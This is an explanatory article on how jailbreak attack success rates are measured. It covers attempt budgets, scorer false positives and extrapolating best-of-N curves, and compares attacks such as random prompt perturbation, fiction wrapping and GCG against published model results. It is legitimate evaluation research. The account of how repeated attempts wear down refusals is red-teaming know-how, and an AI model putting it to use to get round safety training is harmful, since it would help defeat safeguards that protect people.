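# How stopping rules and multiple scorers inflate reported jailbreak success rates

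## What an attack success rate counts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or the text of a phishing email. Developers, academic groups and industry bodies test models against jailbreaks and usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests on which an attack worked. People use this figure to rank attacks, compare models, and judge whether a new safeguard has helped.

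An attack success rate depends on the model and the attack, but also on how many tries each request gets, who or what decides whether a try worked, and when testing stops. Two teams can therefore run the same attack on the same model, calculate the rate correctly, and publish very different percentages.

### From a request to a percentage

A test starts with a list of requests, each describing one harmful task. Papers also call a request a goal, a behaviour or a base prompt. The lists vary widely in size. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry consortium's test suite, used 264, with 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. *HarmBench* (2024), an earlier effort to standardise such tests, has 510.

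The tester makes one or more attempts at each request. An attempt is one prompt sent to the model and the model's response. The prompt may be the request in its original words or a reworked version, such as a translation or a story containing the request. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and an answer the next. The *HarmBench* tests turn this randomness off, which makes repeating a prompt pointless. Nguyen and colleagues left it on because people ordinarily run models that way. The budget, written N, is the maximum number of attempts the tester allows per request.

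A scorer, which many papers call a "judge", then labels each response a success or a failure. The scorer can be a rule that looks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model following written instructions, or a person. Scorers differ in their criteria as well as their accuracy. Under the *HarmBench* criteria, a response succeeds if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, so a malicious script full of bugs still counts. These criteria are meant to measure a model's safeguards rather than its competence. The MLCommons scorer gives each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation.

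Maple and colleagues sometimes failed to reproduce the success rates reported in the papers from which they took their attacks. They attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. Some studies count any response without an explicit refusal as a success, while others require a substantive attempt at the task or a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. Another reason is that older attacks tend to work less well on newer models.

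Many automated attacks need a search scorer while they run, to steer the search for a better prompt and determine when to stop. A final scorer, which may be the same one, produces the reported success rate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used separate scorers. A fast scorer guided the attacks on three Anthropic models, and a panel of five other models later determined which of the apparent successes to count.

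The last step turns all these labels into one number. Under the usual rule, a request counts as a success if the scorer labelled at least one of its attempts a success:

ASR@N = (requests with at least one attempt scored as a success) ÷ (requests tested)

In symbols, let s(i, t) equal 1 if the scorer calls attempt t on request i a success and 0 if it does not. With n requests,

ASR@N = (1/n) × Σᵢ max[ s(i, 1), s(i, 2), …, s(i, N) ]

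The maximum becomes 1 once any attempt scores 1, and later attempts cannot lower it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore write the formula so that testing on a request can stop at the first scored success. With a budget of one attempt, the rate is ASR@1.

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of ten requests, and the scorer finds one success each on six requests and none on the other four. ASR@10 is 60%, but only 6% of the attempts succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while the usual figure is a fraction of requests.

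Not every published ASR follows the usual formula. *HarmBench* defines ASR as the percentage of test cases, meaning individual attack prompts, that succeed. Maple and colleagues divide violating responses by all responses under attack. Franco divides successes by attempts, but what counts as an attempt depends on the attack. In tests against the model Opus 4.8, Franco counted each of 7,826 requests six times for a family of six fixed disguises (encodings, ciphers and the like), so 80 successes in 46,956 attempts gave an ASR of 0.17%. For a tree search, which can send many prompts for one request, Franco counted each request only once, so 667 successes in 7,826 attempts gave an ASR of 8.52%.

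By those printed figures, the search is fifty times as effective. If we count requests instead, the disguises succeeded on between 14 requests (if the 80 successes overlapped as much as possible) and 80 (if they never overlapped), or 0.18% to 1.02%. The search is still much more effective, but its success rate could be as little as eight times theirs.

### The quantity behind the number

An ASR describes one batch of tests. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as how often the attack would work on harmful requests of this kind. Statisticians call that broader quantity the estimand, and the ASR computed from the tests is an estimate of it.

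Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with an imaginary clinical trial. After three years, 65% of patients given a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those given standard care. That difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. Calling the treatment better also makes a claim about patients outside the trial and assumes that three-year survival is a fair test of "better". Now suppose the researchers had counted survivors after two years in the treatment group and after three years in the control group. The shorter period would favor the new treatment, because fewer patients would have had time to die. Recruiting more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not make the comparison valid, because the two numbers estimate different things.

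The attempt budget in a jailbreak test is like the follow-up period in a trial, except that extending it pushes the rate up instead of down. A request that succeeds on the first attempt also counts as a success within fifty, so allowing more attempts can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Jailbreak papers have compared attacks with unequal budgets, although a trial with similarly unequal follow-up periods would not be publishable. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper that compared the best of 392 responses from one attack with a single response from another.

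To state the estimand of a jailbreak test, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of requests the list represents, what access and resources the attacker has, and how the attempts on one request combine. The scorer is the instrument for measuring the estimand and not part of it, because the estimand concerns responses that are actually harmful, however they are scored. A comparison of two success rates can therefore fail because they have different estimands, or because a poor scorer measured a sound estimand badly.

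Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, often seeks only examples of failure, and for that it needs no estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an existence proof and exempt it from their criticism. One truly dangerous response shows that the model can produce such a response, whether the search took three attempts or three thousand, but the number of attempts matters once someone reports a success rate as a percentage.

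### Three complaints about inflated rates

Critics who call a success rate inflated can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

One complaint about reported success rates is that they rise as the tester allows more attempts, even when every success is real. VentureBeat cited an example from the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. The attack was prompt injection, a technique related to jailbreaking, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Against a system that had no safeguards and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the scoring was sound, both rates are correct, the first for an attacker with one try and the second for an attacker with 200.

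A higher rate from a larger budget is therefore valid, as long as the tester states the budget and it suits the assumed attacker. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who sends one prompt and gets one response, so a single attempt is the correct budget. Someone with a script and a paid account can keep trying for as long as the provider allows, and a one-attempt rate would understate what that person can achieve. The 78.6% figure is misleading when quoted without the words "within 200 attempts". More attempts do not always help, though. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

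The usual formula also counts false successes. Every practical scorer sometimes labels a failed response a success, and one such error is enough for the whole request to count as a success. Each further attempt on a request that the attack cannot break is another chance for this error, so more attempts can raise the reported rate without any real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that when an attack draws many samples, a single flagged sample gives very little confidence that the model has actually failed.

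In Franco's two rounds of scoring, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the responses that the search scorer had flagged for one combination of model and attack, and 93.8% for another. The panel can also err, and it required agreement from four of its five members, so some of the rejected responses may have been harmful. Even so, the number of flagged responses was clearly a poor guide to the number of confirmed ones.

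The remaining complaint is that testers can choose what to report after seeing the results. A tester who tries several scorers, budgets or attack settings and reports the combination with the highest rate will tend to report too high a number, even if each rate was computed honestly, because the highest of several noisy rates is usually high partly by luck. The standard precaution is to make these choices using prompts that are not in the test. *HarmBench* reserves 100 of its requests for tuning and 410 for testing. Maple and colleagues picked the strongest settings of each attack on about 15 development prompts, none of which appeared in the benchmark. However, they tuned partly against a model they later tested, and they warn that the attacks' measured effect on that model may be too large.

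A single published rate can have all of these problems at once. Stating the budget doesn't remove false successes, and an excellent scorer doesn't stop a tester from picking the best of ten analyses.

### Scorer errors and a worked example

Two rates describe how a scorer errs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful responses that it labels successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed responses that it labels successes. A response counts as successful here if a careful expert applying the written criterion would judge it so. When Maple and colleagues checked their scorer against human labels, it missed 16.4% of violating responses (a TPR of 83.6%) and flagged 37.9% of safe ones (the FPR).

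Precision is the share of responses scored as successes that really are successes. It depends on how common real successes are as well as on the scorer. At the MLCommons error rates, if 500 of 1,000 responses are truly violating, the scorer flags about 418 of them along with 190 safe ones, for a precision of 69%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are violating, it flags about 84 of them along with 341 safe ones, and precision drops to 20%.

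A scorer's error rates can also shift from one set of responses to another. In the benchmark itself, the same scorer flagged 18.65% of responses under attack. With an FPR of 37.9%, it would have flagged more than that even if every response had been safe, so the error rates from the human check cannot have held in the benchmark.

With real data, nobody knows the correct label for every response, so it is hard to tell how much each choice adds to a reported rate. The constructed study below avoids this problem by using invented numbers, with the true success rates fixed in advance.

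| Part of the 100-request example | Value |
|---|---|
| Requests that the attack can break | 20, each attempt truly succeeding with probability 5% |
| Requests that the attack can never break | 80, every attempt truly failing |
| Budget (N) | 50 attempts per request |
| Scorer's TPR | 90% |
| Scorer's FPR | 1% |

All the chance events in the example, including the scorer's mistakes, are independent. On a breakable request, every attempt has the same 5% chance of succeeding, whatever happened on earlier attempts. Likewise, a false positive on one response doesn't change the chance of one on the next. The study yields 5,000 responses if the tester uses the whole budget on every request, but a stopping rule, which says when attempts on a request end, can reduce that number.

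In real tests, many attacks use each refusal to adjust the next attempt, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. Requests also do not fall neatly into two groups. A scorer that misjudges a response in an odd style will probably misjudge other responses in that style.

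## Choosing how many attempts each request gets

Suppose for now that the scorer never errs, so every scored success is real. Basic probability then shows how fast the success rate grows with the number of attempts per request.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt on some request succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, two in a row both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Under the usual counting rule, a request ends as a failure only if every attempt on it fails, so

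chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, 90 independent attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time, and 400 produce at least one about 98% of the time.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is close to N × p while N × p is small, so ten attempts at p = 1% give a 9.6% chance. The chance reaches about 63% at N = 1/p and 95% at roughly N = 3/p. Reaching 95% therefore takes about 300 attempts for a request that succeeds one time in a hundred, and 3,000 for one that succeeds one time in a thousand. A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time gives little protection against someone who can send several thousand prompts.

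### Why the average rate misleads

The formula holds for a single request with a single p. Using the ASR@1 of a whole test set as p can badly overstate the success rate for larger budgets, because p varies between requests. In the 100-request example, twenty requests succeed 5% of the time and eighty never do, so the true ASR@1 is 20% × 5% = 1%. Putting 1% into the formula with N = 50 gives 39.5%, but the true ASR@50 is 20% × (1 − 0.95^50), or 18.5%.

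| Budget (N) | True ASR@N in the 100-request example | Formula applied to the average p of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 18.5% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 20.0% | 86.6% |

With 50 attempts on each of 100 requests, the tester can expect 50 successes among the 5,000 responses. These all fall on the same 20 requests, whereas the shortcut is calculated as if they were spread over all 100. Most of the successes are repeats on a request that has already succeeded, so they don't raise the success rate. The true rate can never pass 20%, however many attempts each request gets.

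The shortcut overestimates ASR@N for every N above 1 whenever requests differ in p, provided that each request has a fixed p and its attempts are independent. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N bends downward when plotted against p, so the average of its values across requests is lower than its value at the average p.

Two results from the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) show that nearly equal per-attempt success rates can lead to very different results after 200 attempts, depending on how the successes are spread across scenarios. Anthropic tested the model, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, against an automated prompt-injection attacker that made 200 attempts on each scenario. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The formula would turn either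 figure into a success rate of about two thirds. But the attacker broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios (32.5%) and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios (7%), which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts. Neither the 32.5% nor the 7% is precise, because the scenarios are few and the attacker had learned from earlier interactions.

An older benchmark shows the same gap between predicted and measured success rates, which widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injection attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, applied to the 4.7% rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for a hundred.

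The spread can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations, drawing 49 responses per request under each. The configurations varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, along with other parameters. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but it also raised the probability for others from practically zero to a small positive value. Those small probabilities barely affect the single-attempt rate, but 49 attempts are enough to turn many of them into successes.

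### Ten thousand attempts per request

Current interest in very large budgets goes back to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). Its deliberately crude attack makes small random changes to the wording or appearance of a request, sends the result, and repeats until a response counts as harmful or the budget runs out. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 *HarmBench* requests and reviewed by hand every response that the automatic scorer flagged.

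The attack broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unaltered, broke 0.6%. Much of the gain came in the first 100 attempts, which broke 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A run on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request broke half of them and cost $9. Successes on Google's Gemini models tended to come later, with only 22% to 30% of them in the first 100 attempts, compared with 53% to 71% on the Claude and GPT models.

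To describe the growth, Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to each model's results:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

The left side, −log(ASR), is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The constants a and b differ from model to model, and b sets how quickly the success rate rises with extra attempts. The relationship is a straight line on log-log axes, so it is easy to extend beyond the data. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts give a b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53, and the curve gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts.

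Such a curve could save a tester a lot of money. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts on each text request and predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But the forecasts were consistently too low where the final rate was high.

### Predicting a large budget from a small one

A power law is surprising here because the chance that a given request remains unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This chance shrinks exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power of N. The slower curve comes from averaging over requests with very different values of p. The easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so each further attempt breaks a smaller share of the requests that are left.

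*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula. It assumes that each request has its own fixed p, that attempts on it are independent, and that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution. The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and two positive numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. When α is below 1, which Feng and colleagues found to be common, the curve is highest near zero, so many requests almost never succeed.

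Averaging (1 − p)^N over a Beta distribution gives the expected share of requests still unbroken after N attempts:

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N the expression simplifies, and the success rate becomes

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

The exponent α depends on how many requests have p near 0. If many do, α is small and the success rate climbs slowly. (A remark in the paper has this backwards, but the formula is clear.) For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 9% and C is about 1.69. The formula then gives a success rate of 73% at 100 attempts, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. If every request had a p of 9%, practically all of them would succeed within 100 attempts. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly the same as 1 − ASR, so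 the law that Hughes and colleagues fitted matches the one derived from the Beta distribution, with b equal to α.

To use the formula, a tester makes a moderate number of attempts on each request, say 100, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best in most of Feng and colleagues' tests also starts the curve at the measured rate instead of relying on C:

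predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100 ÷ N)^α

A simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as its true p and computes 1 − (1 − p)^N. This avoids the mistake of averaging too early, but its predictions for large budgets are too low. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the method sets p to zero and predicts that the request will never succeed. But a request whose true p is 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

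Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two scorers, using 159 *HarmBench* requests. The Beta method predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives the Beta method's average error as 1.25, but the twelve published results average 1.66.) The Beta method's largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%. Shrinking the test set from 159 requests to 80 raised its average error slightly, from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

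The same experiments show that which attack looks stronger can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds text written by a specially trained model did better on the first attempt than the random changes used by Hughes and colleagues. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2%. A paper that reported only ASR@1 would therefore rank the two attacks in the opposite order from one that reported only ASR@1000.

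Whether the growth follows a power law is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested small open-weight models on up to 400 harmful requests and measured the exponent at different points along the curve instead of fitting a single value. A true power law has the same exponent everywhere, but in Biroli's data it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli explains this with a model in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken requests run out faster as the number of attempts grows.

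Biroli fitted several models to the first 100 attempts and used each to predict the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000. The new model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one target model and 1.9 on another. A power law fitted directly to the curve was off by a factor of up to 20 under some scorers.

These tests cover a few models with three to nine billion parameters. Most of the attacks added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which outsiders cannot do to a commercial system. The main scorer was also poor, and on one model a human check confirmed only 14% of the responses it had flagged. The growth curve therefore describes flagged responses more than harmful ones, although the drift also appeared with a stricter scorer.

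Results from other groups still fit Biroli's account. If the exponent rises with N, a fixed exponent fitted to small budgets will underestimate the success rate at large ones. Hughes and colleagues saw this underestimation on the models with high final rates. Of the twelve predictions by Feng and colleagues, nine were too low, two were too high and one was exact.

Prediction errors matter more when more of the test set remains unbroken. A prediction that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the predicted success rate by a fraction of a percentage point if 0.2% of requests remain, but by 10 points or more if 20% remain. In the published tests, extending a curve tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000, has been accurate to within a few points on average. The accuracy of a hundredfold extension depends much more on which model of the requests is correct.

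Fitting a curve cannot establish that every request will eventually succeed. The Beta distribution and Biroli's bell curve both assume that every request has some positive p, so they predict a success rate that approaches 100% as attempts increase. In the 100-request example, however, the rate stops at 20%. A hundred attempts cannot distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, because the second would fail all hundred 99.9% of the time.

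The size of the test set is another limit, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows that request's own exponential. Biroli argues that this explains a late acceleration that Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported in 2026 as a change in the law of growth.

### Estimating several budgets from one set of attempts

A tester who wants the rate for a budget smaller than the one already run needs no model at all. Suppose the log holds M attempts on a request, of which k succeeded. If we draw N of the M at random, without replacement, the chance that at least one is a success is

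1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M, and C(M − k, N) is zero when fewer than N failures exist. Averaging this over all requests gives an estimate of ASR@N.

Suppose a request has 10 stored attempts, 2 of them successful, and we want to estimate the chance that at least one of 3 attempts succeeds. There are 120 ways to choose 3 attempts from the 10, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Using the observed 20% success rate as the probability of success on each attempt would instead give 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

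The counting method is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the method averages over all such sets of N. Putting k/M into the formula in place of p underestimates the true value on average, again because the curve bends downward. In the 100-request example with 50 stored attempts per request, this shortcut would give an average ASR@50 of 16.1%, while the true value is 18.5%.

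The method comes from tests of code generation. Feng and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for pass@k, the share of programming problems for which at least one of k generated programs is correct. Jailbreak tests use the same method but count harmful responses instead of correct programs. Biroli used it to estimate the whole curve from 10,000 stored attempts per request. The method cannot predict beyond M, and it needs the outcome of every attempt, so the tester has to keep going after a success.

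### When a repeat is not another attempt

This arithmetic applies only when repeated attempts can turn out differently. At temperature zero, the setting used in the *HarmBench* tests, sampling isn't random, so the same prompt should give the same response every time. For that prompt, p is either 0 or 1, and 1 − (1 − p)^N equals p for any N. Running each prompt fifty times at this setting therefore measures ASR@1, even if the result is reported as ASR@50.

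Hughes and colleagues resent unaltered text requests 500 times at temperature zero and saw minimal improvement in the success rate. Even that improvement may have occurred because commercial systems are not perfectly repeatable at temperature zero, due to rounding and the way they spread the computation over many machines. Randomly changing the prompt on each attempt restores variety in the responses. With these changes, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the final success rate on text by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

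The problem is subtler when a tester writes a few variants of a prompt and samples each one many times. Take a breakable request from the 100-request example, and suppose that half of all possible variants work 10% of the time and the other half never work, so the average success rate is still 5%. The probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92% if each attempt uses a new variant, but 50% if they all use the same one, because half the time the tester has picked a variant that never works. Over the whole example, ASR@50 would be 18.5% with a new variant for each attempt and 9.9% with one variant per request. A budget of "50 attempts" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also says what changed from one attempt to the next.

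### Which budget to choose

The argument for a large budget is that real attackers retry and may need only one success. The $9 run against GPT-4o suggests that few people would have to stop at 100 attempts for lack of money. Attackers can also retry on different targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that in prompt injection, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. An attacker who needs only one victim has in effect made a thousand attempts.

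But providers can limit how many messages an account sends and ban accounts that keep sending harmful ones. A test that allows 10,000 attempts on one request usually has no such defences. Anthropic calls its own 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers typically cannot practise on the exact system they are targeting and each further attempt raises the chance of detection. Large budgets can also push every model's success rate above 95%, which makes it hard to tell which model is safer. And when scorers are imperfect, more attempts create more chances for a false positive.

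A tester who has stored enough attempts can report the success rate at several budgets, including one attempt, so readers can pick the budget that matches the attacker they worry about.

Some developers already do this, at least for prompt injection. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 in coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta showed how success rates grew with repeated attempts.

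The table below shows figures from three Anthropic cards. The February figures come from VentureBeat. The July and September figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark replays attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions.

| Model tested | Anthropic card (2026) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Largest budget shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | February | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% at 200 |
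| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | February | not given | not given | 57.1% at 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | not given | 20.0% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | not given | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | not given | 2.0% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% at 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% at 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% at 15 |

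In the July tests, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than fifteen against Claude Opus 5.

Figures from different cards are not directly comparable, even at the same budget. The rate for Claude Opus 5 at 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. Between those cards, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic began running the tests with filters that pass some requests to an older model. According to the later card, this fallback did not weaken resistance to the attacks, so the increase more likely came from the new scenarios and attacks.

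## Giving compared attacks and models the same chances

Suppose a tester runs the attack from the 100-request example twice, once with one attempt per request and once with 50, and presents the results as two different attacks. With a perfect scorer, the first "attack" has a success rate of 1% and the second 18.5%. Published comparisons can contain the same mistake in a less obvious form. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many evaluations leave each attack on its original search settings, so the number of responses differs between attacks.

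### One response against 392

The 392-to-1 comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang's method keeps the request the same and varies the settings that control how the model picks each word. It draws eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. One model picks the most promising response, and a separate classifier labels it a success or failure. Huang and colleagues compared this method with GCG, which uses the model's internal weights to improve a string of characters added to the end of the request. They ran GCG for 500 steps and took one response to the request with the final string. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG.

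With 392 tries, even an attack with a 1% chance per attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once, so the 58-point gap combines any real advantage of the new method with the effect of 391 extra responses. To make the comparison fairer, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced during its optimization, getting a response to each, and counting a success if any of them worked.

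Chouldechova's group also tested how much of the 89% came from the settings and how much from the repetition. Huang and colleagues had credited the settings, claiming that models are more vulnerable under some than under others. If certain settings weakened the model's safeguards, a single response under those settings should succeed more often. In the experiment described earlier, which sampled each setting separately, single-attempt success on the 13B model stayed near 20% under most settings, while best-of-49 success climbed with temperature. On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate rose somewhat with temperature, so the settings may matter a little. But most of the gain came from combining very random output with a rule that counts the best of many responses.

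### Resending the request unchanged

Since repetition alone can raise success rates so much, a new attack should do better than repetition. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 published attacks on 160 requests. Its baseline was a single response to each unmodified request, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best attack reached 88% on that model, but many of the attacks could revise their prompt up to 50 times per request.

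Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the baseline 50 tries per request. They sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to the same model at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the other published attacks had scored below 60% on this model.

The 83% and the 88% come from different scorers, so Chouldechova's group does not compare them directly, although it expects the two scorers to agree on most responses. This may be too optimistic. The group used the classifier from Huang's paper, which Nguyen and colleagues later used in a similar experiment. They sent each of 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The success rate was 80% according to the classifier, 50% according to a language model with stricter instructions, and about 42% in an informal check by hand.

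The choice of requests also affects success rates. Chouldechova's group found that many of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were not harmful. One, for example, asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. A model may well answer such a request without any attack, which raises both the baseline and the attacks' success rates.

Even the stricter 50% is a large effect for an experiment that used no attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 only once, none succeeded. The best of their eight attacks reached 30% on this model under the same strict scorer, but with only one response per request. Finding out whether that attack is weaker than resending would require giving it 100 responses per request too.

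### Rankings that reverse

Nguyen and colleagues also compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, one that wraps the request in layers of fiction and one that repeatedly rephrases it. At first, the fiction attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. The rephrasing attack ran five separate searches of up to five revisions each, for a maximum of 25 responses, and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rephrasing attack's fell to 16%.

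The budget may not explain the whole swing. For the fiction attack, only the number of responses changed, so its rise from 32% to 66% is a fairly clean measure of the effect of four more tries. But the rephrasing attack went from five searches to one in addition to going from 25 responses to five. Each revision builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may never recover, and a single search has no other starting point to fall back on. A tester could separate the two effects by also running five searches of one revision each. This uses the same five responses as one search of five revisions, so any difference would come from how the responses were divided among searches. Nguyen's group also ran each version only once, on 50 requests, and doesn't claim that a repeat would give the same gap.

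Even when two attacks have equal budgets, their ranking can reverse as the budget grows. Feng and colleagues saw this happen within 15 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini, as described earlier. Their fitted distributions imply that a single attempt succeeds about 27% of the time with the specially trained model's text and about 15% with the random changes. At 200 attempts, the measured success rates were 66.9% and 83.3%, respectively.

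Such curves cross when one attack often succeeds on a few requests and the other has a small chance of success on many. Suppose we add a second attack to the 100-request example. It can break only 10 requests, but each attempt on those 10 has a 50% chance of success.

| Budget (N) | First attack: 20 requests, 5% per attempt | Second attack: 10 requests, 50% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
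| 5 | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| 14 | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 18.5% | 10.0% |

After five attempts, the second attack has broken nearly all the requests it can, while the first continues to break new ones and overtakes it on the fourteenth attempt.

A study by He and colleagues found a crossing of this kind when it gave 11 attacks up to 100 calls each on 200 *HarmBench* requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack in which a helper model grows and prunes a tree of prompts had a 60.5% success rate after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random changes. After 100 calls, random changes had the higher rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. Both rankings are correct, but the first is relevant to an attacker whose account the provider will soon block, and the second to one who can keep going.

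The ranking of models can also change with the amount of computation an attack uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training, using an attack in which a second language model revises the prompt after each failure. The original model was harder to break when the attack used little computation, but the safety-trained version was harder to break when it used more. After ten steps, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version.

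Testing two models with a single attack is also not enough to rank them, even when the budgets match. In the 100-call tests by He and colleagues, which model looked safer depended on the attack. Random changes broke 92.0% of requests on one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and 54.5% on GPT-4o, while the tree search broke 58.0% on the gpt-oss model and 85.0% on GPT-4o.

### Setting up a matched comparison

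Each attack should get the same number of scored responses on each request. A workable rule from He and colleagues counts every response the tested model generates as one call, including refusals and blocked outputs, so a batch of ten responses counts as ten calls. Some attacks cannot use the whole call budget. Eight fixed templates at temperature zero, for example, produce no new responses after eight calls, so He's group reports the success rate at eight calls and uses it for any larger budget.

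The number of responses generated can differ from the number scored. The rephrasing attack in Nguyen's original comparison generated up to 25 responses per request, but the final choice was among only the last revision from each of its five searches. A tester should record both numbers, because the first measures how many times the attacker had to contact the model and the second measures how many chances there were for a success, real or false.

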